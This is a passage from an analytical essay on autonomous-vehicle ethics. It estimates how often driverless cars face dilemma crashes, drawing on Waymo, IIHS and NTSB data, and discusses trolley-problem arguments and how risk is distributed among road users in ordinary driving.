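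Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap. With 64 crashes, the 95 per cent interval for Waymo's rate is about 1.0 to 1.6. The researchers' judgement about which crashes were worth reporting adds more uncertainty than chance does. Results also varied between cities: Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to compare. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81 per cent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

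Together, the two comparisons set a first limit on how common dilemma crashes can be, though neither measures dilemmas. Waymo's cars were in roughly one injury crash per 1.5 million miles, so dilemma crashes that injured somebody and involved contact with the car cannot have been more frequent than that.

### Mostly other drivers hitting the car

The types of crash narrow the possibilities further. These are the main groups of injury crashes in Waymo's data to June 2026.

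| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Secondary crash, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 |
| Vehicles crossing or turning at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Vehicles colliding side to side | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

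Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions, and the Waymo was usually the car in front. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS study, found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos only 40 per cent less often than they ran into the back of human-driven cars.

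Other data show the same pattern. In 266 of the 970 California reports, the largest group, another vehicle hit a stationary self-driving car from behind. Only 17 reports were in the group for pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people. Some of the cars had a test driver on board, so not all of these crashes were driverless.

Andriola, Chitturi and colleagues (2026), in *Road User-Automated Vehicle Expectancies, Interactions, and Safety*, compared 555 crashes involving Waymo and Cruise cars with 39,270 records of crashes involving human drivers. They turned each crash into a sequence of events and used software to group similar sequences. Groups of pedestrian and cyclist crashes appeared only in the human data. In 26 per cent of the self-driving crashes, one of the vehicles had been stationary, and it was nearly always the self-driving car. That was twice the share of human crashes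 in which a vehicle had been stationary.

In Goodall's example, a car waiting at a red light has almost no control over who gets hurt when another driver runs into it. Rear-end collisions therefore mostly support the argument that driverless cars rarely have to choose whom to harm. The exceptions are crashes in which the front car had just braked to protect somebody else.

### Reading the serious crashes one by one

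The newsletter Understanding AI has repeatedly reviewed the federal reports of driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. One review covered 45 crashes from mid-February to mid-August 2025, and a later one covered 78 from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026. The 78 crashes break down as follows.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
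| Another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another vehicle or a cyclist collided with a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nothing touched the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

Neither review describes a car choosing between two people, but the reviewers were asking who was at fault, not whether the car faced such a choice. A car may have to choose whom to hit even when someone else is entirely at fault, and it can also cause a crash without having that choice.

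In six of the 48 crashes in which a Waymo was hit from behind, it was giving way to a pedestrian or another vehicle. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) describes a similar crash in Denver in August 2026, in which another car ran into a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. The police cited the other car's driver for following too closely.

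Some of these crashes might technically qualify as dilemmas. If the Waymo would have hit the pedestrian by continuing, and the car behind was too close for it to stop without a collision, then every option ended in a crash and the options harmed different people. There was no dilemma if gentler or earlier braking would have avoided both collisions, and the published descriptions are not enough to tell which was the case. Even if some of these crashes were dilemmas, the choice was easy, because almost any ranking of outcomes would accept a low-speed collision between two cars to avoid running over a pedestrian.

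Animals caused harder cases. In May 2025, a cat crossed the road in front of a Waymo in Phoenix. Understanding AI reports that the car braked suddenly but hit the cat, which ran away, and that several cars behind then crashed into the Waymo and each other. Nobody was hurt, though an airbag went off. In December, another Waymo in Phoenix braked and changed lanes after a dog entered the road, and another vehicle hit it from behind.

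Driving on would probably not have harmed any person, so these were not dilemma crashes, but a simple ranking of people above animals could still have mattered. A car that follows this ranking should brake less sharply for a cat when traffic is close behind. The reports do not show whether either car took the vehicles behind it into account.

### Swerves and people thrown into the road

Driverless cars sometimes swerve to avoid a collision. FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on video* describes footage of a person falling off a scooter into the path of a Waymo, which swerved and missed them. In May 2026, another Waymo steered round a car that had hit a freeway wall and stopped in front of it, as shown in KABC's *Waymo driverless car avoids crash on 10 Freeway in LA, video shows* (2026). Both Waymos had somewhere safe to go, so neither faced a dilemma. Waymo's co-chief executive posted both videos, and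 a company has little reason to publicise swerves that went wrong.

A human test driver in a Waymo car came closer to exchanging one collision for another. According to Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), he reacted quickly to avoid what he thought would be a collision, and his reaction contributed to a different one that injured a member of the public.

In other cases, a driverless car has been drawn into a crash after a human driver hit a pedestrian. In San Francisco in 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over to the side of the road. To avoid dragging her, the car only had to stay where it was, so a ranking of victims would not have helped.

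Two similar crashes happened in the summer of 2026, after the period that Waymo's published figures cover. In Los Angeles, a car hit a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026). In Dallas, a man died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car*, 2026). Neither report suggests that the Waymo could have chosen to hit somebody else.

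### The child in Santa Monica

The best-documented crash between a driverless car and a child happened on 23 January 2026, near an elementary school in Santa Monica. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents. An empty Waymo was travelling north at 17 mph (27 km/h) past a queue of five cars facing the other way. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car and ran across the road, passing between that car and a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her with the part of the car near its front right headlight. She suffered minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

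Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car had slowed to less than 6 mph before the impact. It estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That estimate comes from the company's own model and assumes that the human driver would have got into the same situation.

A more cautious driver might have been going more slowly. Since braking distance grows with the square of speed, the distance in which the Waymo slowed from 17 to 6 mph would have been enough to stop a car travelling at

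$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 16 \text{ mph}$$

The speed limit where the Waymo hit the girl was 25 mph, but a 15 mph limit had ended about 40 feet earlier. If the Waymo had still been travelling at 15 mph when she appeared, the same braking would probably have stopped it before it reached her. This estimate is rough because the published speeds are approximate.

It's unclear whether the car had any other option. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children and a crossing guard in the area, but the published accounts do not specify whether any of them would have been in the way if the Waymo had swerved. The regulator opened its investigation to find out whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, not whom it should have hit. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*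 reports that, according to federal records, this was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child.

### Replaying 72 fatal crashes

Fatal crashes are too rare for a small fleet to learn much from its own record. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues therefore tested Waymo's February 2021 software on reconstructions of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017 (*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, 2021).

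An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police records without knowing what the reconstructions were for. Waymo's researchers then simulated each crash with their software in place of one of the human drivers, timing it so that the vehicles would still collide if nobody reacted. In the simulation, the other road user never tried to avoid the crash. The researchers ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

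Of 107 fatal crashes, 72 were suitable. Some allowed the software to take either driver's place, which made 91 simulations.

| Role the software took | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator, who made the first unexpected move | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder, who had to react to it | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

As initiator, the software avoided every crash by driving normally, for instance by staying in its lane or stopping at a red light. As responder, it avoided 32 crashes (82 per cent), and only 12 of those required hard braking or sharp steering. In the three crashes whose outcome did not change, another vehicle ran into the back of the simulated car.

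This supports the second premise of the argument from rarity, that careful driving prevents most situations in which a car might have to choose. Much of the benefit comes from attention alone. The Robot Report described a later comparison by Waymo that used crashes from Chandler. A model of a human driver who was never distracted or impaired prevented 62 per cent of the collisions, and Waymo's software prevented 75 per cent.

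The four less severe crashes are the most likely to involve a dilemma. In each, another vehicle turned left across the simulated car's path at the last moment. The software reduced the impact speed by 19 to 66 per cent but could not avoid the crash. Scanlon and colleagues generally did not know what other traffic was nearby, so nobody can tell whether swerving would have endangered someone else.

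The sample also left out crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, and all the crashes with recorded road conditions happened on dry roads. Since every crash had originally involved human drivers, the study could not include new kinds of crash that driverless cars might cause. The researchers warned against treating the study as a full estimate of the software's safety.

### What zero in 271 million miles would prove

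Suppose that none of Waymo's 271.3 million miles contained a dilemma crash. The true rate could still be above zero, because rare events may fail to occur by luck. If dilemma crashes happen independently at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

The usual upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Solving for λ gives

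$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{271.3 \text{ million}}$$

or about one dilemma crash per 90 million miles. This is the same rule of three that applies to testing a network without finding an error.

Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so one dilemma crash per 90 million miles would mean about 36,000 a year. That is 0.6 per cent of the 5.9 million crashes that American police recorded in 2022. It is also the highest number consistent, at this level of confidence, with a record with no such crashes. The true number could be a few dozen or none.

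Nobody has published a check of all of Waymo's crashes for possible dilemmas, so the assumption that there were none is unconfirmed. Some of the crashes in which a car gave way to a pedestrian might qualify, and if even a few do, the upper bound on how often dilemmas occur rises quickly.

| Dilemma crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper bound on the rate | Most per year over 3.3 trillion miles |
|---|---|---|
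| 0 | One per 91 million miles | 36,000 |
| 1 | One per 57 million miles | 58,000 |
| 3 | One per 35 million miles | 94,000 |
| 6 | One per 23 million miles | 144,000 |

A stricter estimate would count only miles for which someone has examined each serious crash. Understanding AI estimates that Waymo's cars drove at least 100 million miles during the period covered by its review of 78 crashes. If no dilemmas occurred in that distance, the rate could still be as high as one per 33 million miles, or about 99,000 a year. Even this estimate assumes that all six crashes that happened while giving way were avoidable, and that crashes too minor to injure anyone or set off an airbag involved no dilemmas.

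Scaling up to the whole country is also risky because Waymo's miles come mostly from city streets in places with mild winters. At higher speeds, a car can more often steer around somebody but not stop in time, and on ice it may be able to do neither. The calculation also assumes that every car in America drives like a Waymo. Human drivers, and driverless cars from less careful companies, might get into dilemmas more often.

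### Data that would tighten the bound

More miles would lower the upper bound, but slowly. To bring it down to 1,000 dilemma crashes a year, driverless cars would have to drive about 9.9 billion miles without one. Waymo's total rose by about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would need nearly 50 more years, although its fleet is growing.

Combining companies' records would be quicker. Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. If those miles also contained no dilemma crashes, the combined upper bound would fall to about 25,000 a year. But the Chinese government does not publish crash data. In the United States, only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, according to IIHS, and Tesla removes the narratives from the public versions of its crash reports.

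The most useful evidence is probably already in the companies' logs. For each serious crash, a company could use the recorded positions and speeds of everyone nearby to simulate the manoeuvres the car could physically have performed, and publish whom each one would have hit. It could then count the dilemmas, which are the crashes in which every manoeuvre would have hit someone, but not always the same people. The company could run the same simulations for near misses, which are much more common than crashes, to see how often a car had only one safe manoeuvre.

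Regulators could then add the result to the crash report as a single field. Researchers now have to infer what happened from written narratives, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their method of coding these by hand is "unsustainable" as fleets and the number of incidents grow.

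## Whether a rare choice still needs a rule

Complete crash logs would show how often a driverless car has to choose whom to hit, but not whether its makers should prepare for that choice. Critics who think they need not prepare usually argue like this:

1. Dilemma crashes almost never happen.
2. What almost never happens need not guide the design of a car.
3. So trolley cases are irrelevant to the design of self-driving cars.

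This conclusion is stronger than the claim that a collision-preference hierarchy is not worth building, because someone could accept that claim and still learn something about cars from imagined cases.

### The engineers' case

Karl Iagnemma, a self-driving car executive, argued in a 2018 article for the World Economic Forum that collisions resembling trolley cases never appear in the news or in court judgments, whereas about 40,200 people died on American roads in 2016. A federal study had identified driver error as the critical reason for 94 per cent of crashes, and he wanted policymakers to concentrate on causes such as alcohol and texting.

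Iagnemma argued that automation need not create more dilemmas. A computer can choose between victims in an emergency when a human driver has no time to think, but he said the same fast perception and reactions allow the car to avoid the collision, or at least to hit something more slowly. A car can also take many paths, unlike a trolley on its track. Even if dilemmas were common, he doubted that regulators could do much about them, since nobody agrees on the answers. He also worried that people overestimate vivid dangers, so talk of cars choosing victims could delay vehicles that are safer than human drivers. According to Stanford HAI, manufacturers similarly say that they are programming cars to be safe, not programming trolley problems.

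The lack of news stories and court cases about dilemma crashes is weak evidence that they are rare. To recognise one, a reporter or judge would have to know what else the driver could have done, and crash reports rarely record that.

David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, goes further than Iagnemma. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (August 2026) reports his view that the problem is a myth because, in theory, a self-driving car could never face an accident it cannot prevent. The magazine adds, "Vraiment ?" (Really?). Taken literally, the claim is false, since other drivers regularly run into stationary Waymos. It is more plausible if Twohig meant only accidents the car causes, but a dilemma crash can begin with somebody else's mistake. The evidence shows at most that dilemmas are rare.

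Opponents reply that rare events add up. *All things equal* (2025), a study of how experts on autonomous vehicles answer trolley cases, argues that life-and-death situations are bound to occur when millions of cars drive billions of miles a year. That is true, but most deadly situations on the road do not involve a choice of victims. Waymo's record is consistent with anywhere from zero to tens of thousands of crashes with such a choice each year across the United States.

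### Keeling and the ideal gas law

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, calls this the "Not Going to Happen Argument". He accepts for the sake of argument that cars will never meet a trolley case, and replies that the conclusion still does not follow. It needs a further premise, that a type of case matters to design only if cars will encounter it. Keeling rejects that premise by comparing trolley cases to the ideal gas law:

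$$PV = nRT$$

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The law describes a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law predicts the behaviour of real gases well in a wide range of conditions. Keeling thinks trolley cases can likewise show which properties of an act make it right or wrong, without the complications of a real road.

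Keeling applies this to a claim by the researchers de Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake and let him slide into the crowd, killing people, or accelerate into him, killing him but deflecting the skid. If harm were all that mattered, the car would have to ram him. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake, so it must also matter whether the car does harm or merely allows it.

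The example is a good objection to the view that only harm matters, but de Freitas and his colleagues may not hold that view, since a main safety goal need not be the only moral consideration. The distinction between doing and allowing harm is also less useful in most of the crashes people argue about. In Keeling's example the danger comes from the motorcycle, but when the car itself is about to hit somebody, it will do harm whichever way it goes, like Foot's tram.

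The comparison with gases shows that unreal cases can be informative. But physicists also know when the ideal gas law fails and by how much. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin (27 °C) in a 25-litre container, the law agrees to within half a per cent with van der Waals's equation, which corrects for the size of molecules and the attraction between them. In a half-litre container, the ideal law gives 50 bar and the corrected equation gives 40, and anyone can check both predictions with a pressure gauge.

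Moral philosophers can test a principle from an idealised case only against their judgements about more realistic cases, and those may be the judgements they were unsure of in the first place. One realistic detail can also change people's judgement. In Lawlor's example, people who would divert a trolley onto a side track may refuse to send a car onto a pavement.

Keeling answers that if a property matters in the ideal case, we should presume it matters on the road unless there is good reason to think real cases are radically different. This seems reasonable for a broad distinction, such as the one between doing and allowing harm, but it is much less convincing for exact weights, such as how many pensioners' lives a car should treat as equal to one child's.

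Keeling also agrees with the engineers more than his title suggests. Some philosophers have turned trolley cases into algorithms for crashes. One by Leben compares everyone's chances of survival and picks the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance. Keeling objects that such algorithms require knowledge a car will not have and explicit rules that do not fit the way engineers build the software, and he calls this objection "decisive". He defends trolley cases as a way to inform discussions between engineers, philosophers and other people affected by the design, but he does not defend the need for a ranking.

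### What a rule might save

A case can be relevant to design and still not deserve much of an engineer's time. Suppose a team can either write a rule for dilemma crashes or spend the same effort on preventing ordinary crashes. The number of lives the rule saves each year is

$$N \times s \times d$$

where N is the number of dilemma crashes, s is the share of them in which the rule changes what the car does, and d is the average number of deaths that each change prevents. Nobody has measured any of these, so the comparison depends on assumptions:

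- Every vehicle in the United States is driverless, and 80 per cent fewer people die than in 2024. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, gives the 2024 total as 39,254, so about 7,850 people would still die each year. The 80 per cent is a guess based on Waymo's injury crashes.
- The rule changes the car's action in one dilemma crash in ten.
- Each change prevents 0.047 deaths. This is the difference between braking into five people and swerving into one in the earlier example of a car travelling at 50 km/h.

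| Dilemma crashes a year | Lives the rule saves a year | Share of all deaths that the same effort would have to prevent to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 36,000 | 169 | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 0.06% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.006% |

The first row uses the upper bound for a fleet that drives like Waymo's, assuming Waymo's cars have not yet met a dilemma. Even at that bound, the rule would save only about a twentieth as many people as distracted driving killed in 2024, which Defant puts at 3,208. With 1,000 dilemma crashes a year, an improvement in ordinary driving that prevented one death in every 1,600 would do more good than the rule.

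These figures support Iagnemma's view, with two reservations. Once a company has dealt with the more common causes of crashes, another month of work on ordinary driving may prevent very few deaths, so working on the rule could become the better use of that time. Counting lives also ignores fairness. A rule that forbids a car to consider age might save nobody, but its supporters' aim is equal treatment rather than fewer deaths.

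Some people also prefer prevention for moral reasons. Nyholm recounts that the novelist Dorothy Allison, asked whether to send the only lifeboat to one person or to five, refused to choose and said the proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats. The philosopher Allen Wood thinks the same about many trolley cases. But a shipping company can both buy more lifeboats and tell its crew how to fill them. Prevention competes with a rule only when the two need the same money, time or training data.

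### Rare crashes and public trust

The Moral Machine's creators acknowledge that dilemmas may be rare. Bonnefon and colleagues write in their study of buyers' attitudes, reproduced in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, that such situations "may be exceedingly rare". Rahwan, quoted in a 2017 World Economic Forum article, also accepted that the scenarios look very unrealistic. He said car designers still need an answer because the overall principle by which an algorithm decides relative risk matters, rather than a specific accident.

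If Rahwan is right, the rule would also matter outside dilemma crashes, so the rarity of those crashes would not make it pointless. But Moral Machine players chose between certain deaths, so their answers do not provide a principle for weighing a small risk to one person against a larger risk to another.

In their response to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues also wrote that self-driving cars will inevitably kill people, but that deaths which "ethically offend the public and derail the industry" are avoidable. On this view, even a single crash could matter a great deal if it turned people against the cars.

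Under the assumptions above, if a complete switch to driverless cars prevented 80 per cent of road deaths, it would save about 31,400 lives a year, or 86 a day. With 1,000 dilemma crashes a year, a scandal that delayed the switch by a single day would cause as many deaths as the rule would prevent in 18 years. The same calculation supports Iagnemma, because a frightening public debate about whom cars should kill could cause the same delay. The disagreement depends on whether people lose more trust from hearing about a rule or from a crash that happens without one, which neither side measured.

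One incident suggests that people care about such rules even before a crash happens. In 2016, Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver-assistance systems at Mercedes-Benz, said that if a car could be sure of saving only one person, it should "save the one in the car". After an outcry, which Nyholm describes, von Hugo said that his remarks had been taken out of context and that Mercedes had not decided to put its cars' owners first. The reaction supports Awad and colleagues' view that companies cannot ignore public opinion. But because announcing a rule caused the trouble, a company might also conclude that saying nothing is safer.

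### A car without a rule still does something

VentureBeat's article *Moral Machine is learning how we want self-driving cars to kill* concludes that regulators and engineers will eventually have to agree on an answer to program into cars. Hübner and White (2018) point out in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that a car will react to an unavoidable accident in some way, whether its makers planned the reaction or it simply results from how the car controls its driving in general. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (2021) goes further, concluding that somebody has to program cars to handle accidents because cars cannot avoid all of them, however infrequent they are.

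nuTonomy's staged collision is a good example of an unplanned reaction. The car at first swerved into the opposite lane, although the engineers had not decided that the vehicle there was the better one to hit. A company that never ran such a test could sell a car with the same tendency and not know it.

Makers therefore cannot avoid responsibility for a crash just by leaving the rule out, but that doesn't mean they need to rank victims. Davnall's rule of braking in a straight line is a deliberate choice that ranks nobody. An unplanned reaction may also be acceptable if it has no pattern. If random noise in a camera image determines which of two pedestrians a car hits, some people would consider that as fair as tossing a coin. It would not be like a coin toss if the car usually hit the shorter person because its software detected short people later. A company could look for such patterns by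 simulating thousands of dilemmas and counting who gets hit, which would be much easier than getting the public to agree on a ranking.

The point about silence also applies to everything else that designers leave out. A car will do something if a piano falls into the road, but nobody blames its makers for not writing a rule for that. Designers should have to defend leaving out a rule only if they could have foreseen the situation and handled it better at a reasonable cost. How often the situation arises affects both conditions, so the argument from rarity still has some force.

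### Other differences between trolleys and cars

Some critics reject the trolley comparison for reasons unrelated to how rare unavoidable crashes are. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) identify differences in responsibility, certainty and the situation in which people make the decision.

Philosophy students often ask whether they would go to prison for pushing the man off the footbridge. Their teachers usually tell them to set the question aside, which nobody can do after a real crash. Gibea and Uszkai, discussing similar objections by Himmelreich, add that anyone deciding how a car should drive in San Francisco or Guangzhou has to consider the law there. Responsibility may also affect who should bear the danger. Nyholm reports that Kamm and another philosopher, Antti Kauppinen, both argue that the people on the tracks are usually equally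 innocent, whereas a reckless driver who causes an emergency may fairly have to bear more of the risk.

Keeling replies that leaving out one moral consideration does not make the others irrelevant. That is correct, but a car's designers would have to weigh responsibility against the number of people in danger, and they cannot learn how from cases in which everyone is innocent. Hübner and White are more optimistic about the older literature and think Foot's and Thomson's early papers help distinguish people who are involved in a dangerous situation from people who are not, a distinction the German ethics commission also used.

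Nyholm and Smids argue that reasoning about risks is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling answers that the standard formula for choosing under uncertainty, like Goodall's, keeps the moral value of each outcome separate from its probability, so trolley cases can help people decide the values whatever the probabilities are.

This works less well if how a car shares out risk matters morally in itself. Suppose one manoeuvre will certainly kill one person, and another gives each of a hundred people a 1 per cent chance of dying. Both have one expected death, but many people would think the second fairer. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough that their values can include this kind of fairness. But cases with certain deaths cannot show how much this fairness matters, because nobody in them faces a mere chance of dying.

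Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest simply writing better thought experiments, which can include a switch that works 80 per cent of the time or a legal penalty for the person who throws it. Nyholm himself now thinks the comparison with trolleys is at least indirectly useful, because listing the differences helps identify what matters in real crashes.

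The remaining difference is harder to remove by rewriting the case. A car's designers decide in advance for a whole fleet, whereas a bystander at a switch decides alone, on the spot, about one trolley. The designers' choice about one kind of situation can also change how the cars behave in others.

### Two programmers and one principle

Basl and Behrends call people "trolley optimists" if they would find the right answer to a trolley case and program a car to copy it in a similar crash, and "trolley pessimists" if they think this is a mistake. They side with the pessimists, but they think the real reason is that self-driving cars rely on machine learning, not the usual objections about unrealistic cases and uncertain outcomes.

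They imagine two programmers arguing about training data. One wants to use only ordinary driving. The other wants half the data to be unavoidable accidents, because the car must do the right thing in them even if they are rare. The first replies that so much accident data could make the car worse at ordinary driving and might even cause more accidents.

Suppose both accept the principle of saving as many lives as possible, perhaps because of the original trolley case. They may then be right to leave accidents out of the training data, even if the resulting car would occasionally steer into five people to avoid one. The car would make the opposite of the recommended choice in the trolley case, but the programmers would have followed the principle behind that choice. On the earlier estimates, a rule would save about five lives a year if there were 1,000 dilemma crashes. If training the car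 to follow the rule raised all other road deaths by just 0.1 per cent, or about eight a year, it would cause more deaths than the rule prevented.

The argument holds only if training a car for accidents conflicts with training it for ordinary driving, and some systems may avoid that conflict. nuTonomy's engineers changed their car's choice by editing one line of a ranking, and a separate safety layer can reject a path without changes to the main network's training.

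The argument from rarity also suits principles about totals better than prohibitions. Programmers who want to save the most lives can accept a bad result in one rare crash in exchange for fewer crashes overall. But a programmer who believes that a car must never swerve into a bystander on the pavement cannot make up for one such swerve by preventing two crashes elsewhere. For that programmer, the car must follow the prohibition however rarely the case occurs.

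## Whether the three reasons hold for risk in ordinary driving

A rule against swerving into bystanders covers only emergencies. In ordinary driving, a car that moves over to give a cyclist more room makes one collision slightly less likely and another slightly more likely. Some philosophers and engineers think the main moral question about self-driving cars is risk distribution, or how a car's driving divides the chance and severity of harm among road users.

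### Ten centimetres between a cyclist and a lorry

Suppose a self-driving car passes a cyclist on its right while a lorry travels alongside in the lane to its left, with about a metre clear on each side. A collision is very unlikely, but moving 10 cm away from the cyclist brings the car 10 cm closer to the lorry.

The following figures are invented. From the middle of the gap, the car touches the cyclist in 10 of every 100 million passes and the lorry in another 10. Each extra 10 cm of room lowers the chance of contact by 20 per cent, and each 10 cm less raises it by 25 per cent. Touching the cyclist causes a serious injury half the time. Touching the lorry seriously injures somebody in the car a tenth of the time. If the car moves x steps of 10 cm towards the lorry, the expected number of serious injuries per 100 million passes is

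$$H(x) = 5 \times 0.8^{x} + 1.25^{x}$$

where the first term counts cyclists and the second counts people in the car.

| Position of the car | Collisions | Cyclists seriously injured | Car passengers seriously injured | All serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm towards the cyclist | 22.0 | 7.81 | 0.64 | 8.45 |
| Middle | 20.0 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| 10 cm towards the lorry | 20.5 | 4.00 | 1.25 | 5.25 |
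| 20 cm towards the lorry | 22.0 | 3.20 | 1.56 | 4.76 |
| 30 cm towards the lorry | 24.7 | 2.56 | 1.95 | 4.51 |
| 40 cm towards the lorry | 28.5 | 2.05 | 2.44 | 4.49 |
| 50 cm towards the lorry | 33.8 | 1.64 | 3.05 | 4.69 |

A designer who wants the fewest collisions keeps the car in the middle. One who wants the fewest serious injuries moves it about 36 cm towards the lorry, even though it then has a third more collisions. One who cares only about the passengers moves it towards the cyclist.

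Nobody on the road would notice the first 10 cm, which lowers the cyclist's risk on a single pass from 5 in 100 million to 4 in 100 million. But if a million cars each make eleven such passes a day, that adds up to about 4 billion passes a year, and the 10 cm prevents about 40 serious injuries to cyclists and causes about 10 to passengers.

The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone, and it must wait where the law requires more room than the gap allows. But waiting delays the passengers and the traffic behind, and cyclists dislike having a car close behind them for long. One of the specialists Suryana and colleagues interviewed said that a car that put zero risk first might never move.

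### From trolley cases to risk management

Goodall's 2014 papers dealt with crashes, but *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) covers driving in general. Goodall accepted that trolley cases help frame the discussion and test ethical theories. But he argued that cars must assess dangers constantly, and that deciding how to share those dangers among road users is partly an ethical matter. He proposed using methods from risk management, which planners apply to hazards such as floods and radiation. These methods multiply the severity of each harm by its probability and compare the totals, as his 2014 formula for crashes did.

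Goodall thought that a person's exposure should depend not just on the totals but also on how vulnerable they are, whether they took on the risk voluntarily and whether they consented to it. The passengers in the example chose their ride and benefit from it, which might justify moving the car even further from the cyclist than 36 cm.

*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes a 2014 Google patent for a car that may move away from a truck on one side even if that brings it closer to a small car on the other. Goodall objected that, over millions of miles, this would transfer risk from truck drivers to the drivers of small cars without anyone's consent. He also worried about cars that leave a longer gap behind vehicles that do more damage in a crash. Small, cheap cars might then be in more of the collisions, and their owners may be poorer.

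In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) argued for studying what he calls mundane situations, such as a left turn across traffic or a pedestrian crossing with a blocked view. He gave two reasons why these are harder for a car than for a person. First, a person can be told to slow down, but software must be given a specific speed, and the right one depends on details such as how close the next car is and how many people walk there at that hour. Second, a carmaker's software repeats the same habit at every crossing, so it has a much larger effect than one person's driving. A slightly lower speed everywhere would prevent some injuries but slow a whole city's traffic.

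Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019), linked this kind of choice to the older debate with the idea of a statistical trolley. As Krügel and Uhl explain, if a traffic situation occurs a million times, some collisions are bound to happen even though each one was avoidable. Whoever sets the car's position therefore influences who is hit. A bull bar, the metal frame fitted to the front of some cars, also shifts risk, because it protects the vehicle but can worsen a pedestrian's injuries.

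Krügel and Uhl object that the statistical trolley leaves out the trade-off between how likely a collision is and how severe it would be. In the cyclist example, moving the car changes the number of collisions as well as who suffers them, whereas a trolley hits somebody on either track.

### Letting people position the car

In December 2021, Krügel and Uhl ran an online experiment with 1,807 people in Germany, a sample that matched the population by age, gender and federal state. Each participant saw one of 29 drawings of a self-driving car between two other road users, and could slide the car to any of 99 positions. Any collision would kill everyone involved, but the chance of one was very small. It was lowest in the middle and rose exponentially towards either side, as red bars on the screen showed.

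The researchers varied how many people were in the neighbouring cars, whether the road user on the right was a cyclist or a car with one person in it, and whether the self-driving car was empty or carried the participant.

When each neighbouring car held one person, participants put the empty self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When one neighbouring car held more people than the other, they left that car more room on average. The fitted trend implies that increasing the number of people in one car from one to five, with one person still in the other, moved the self-driving car by about nine of the 99 steps when it was empty and by between six and seven when participants imagined being inside, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

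The participants inside the car accepted a slightly higher risk of dying to protect a larger number of strangers. By contrast, Bonnefon and colleagues' participants did not want to buy cars that would sacrifice them. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more generous when they face a risk than when they face certain death, just as more people would enter a burning building to save a child if they had a chance of surviving. In a follow-up with 108 of the same participants, 92 per cent knew that the middle was the safest place for the car, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result.

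Participants gave up nothing by being generous, though, and Krügel and Uhl recommend repeating the experiment with money at stake. The nine steps were also less than a fifth of the distance from the middle to the edge. In an earlier version of the paper, Krügel and Uhl (2022) reported that 4,104 people took part and that they included only the 1,807 who answered two control questions correctly. These participants may have been more careful thinkers than the population they were meant to represent.

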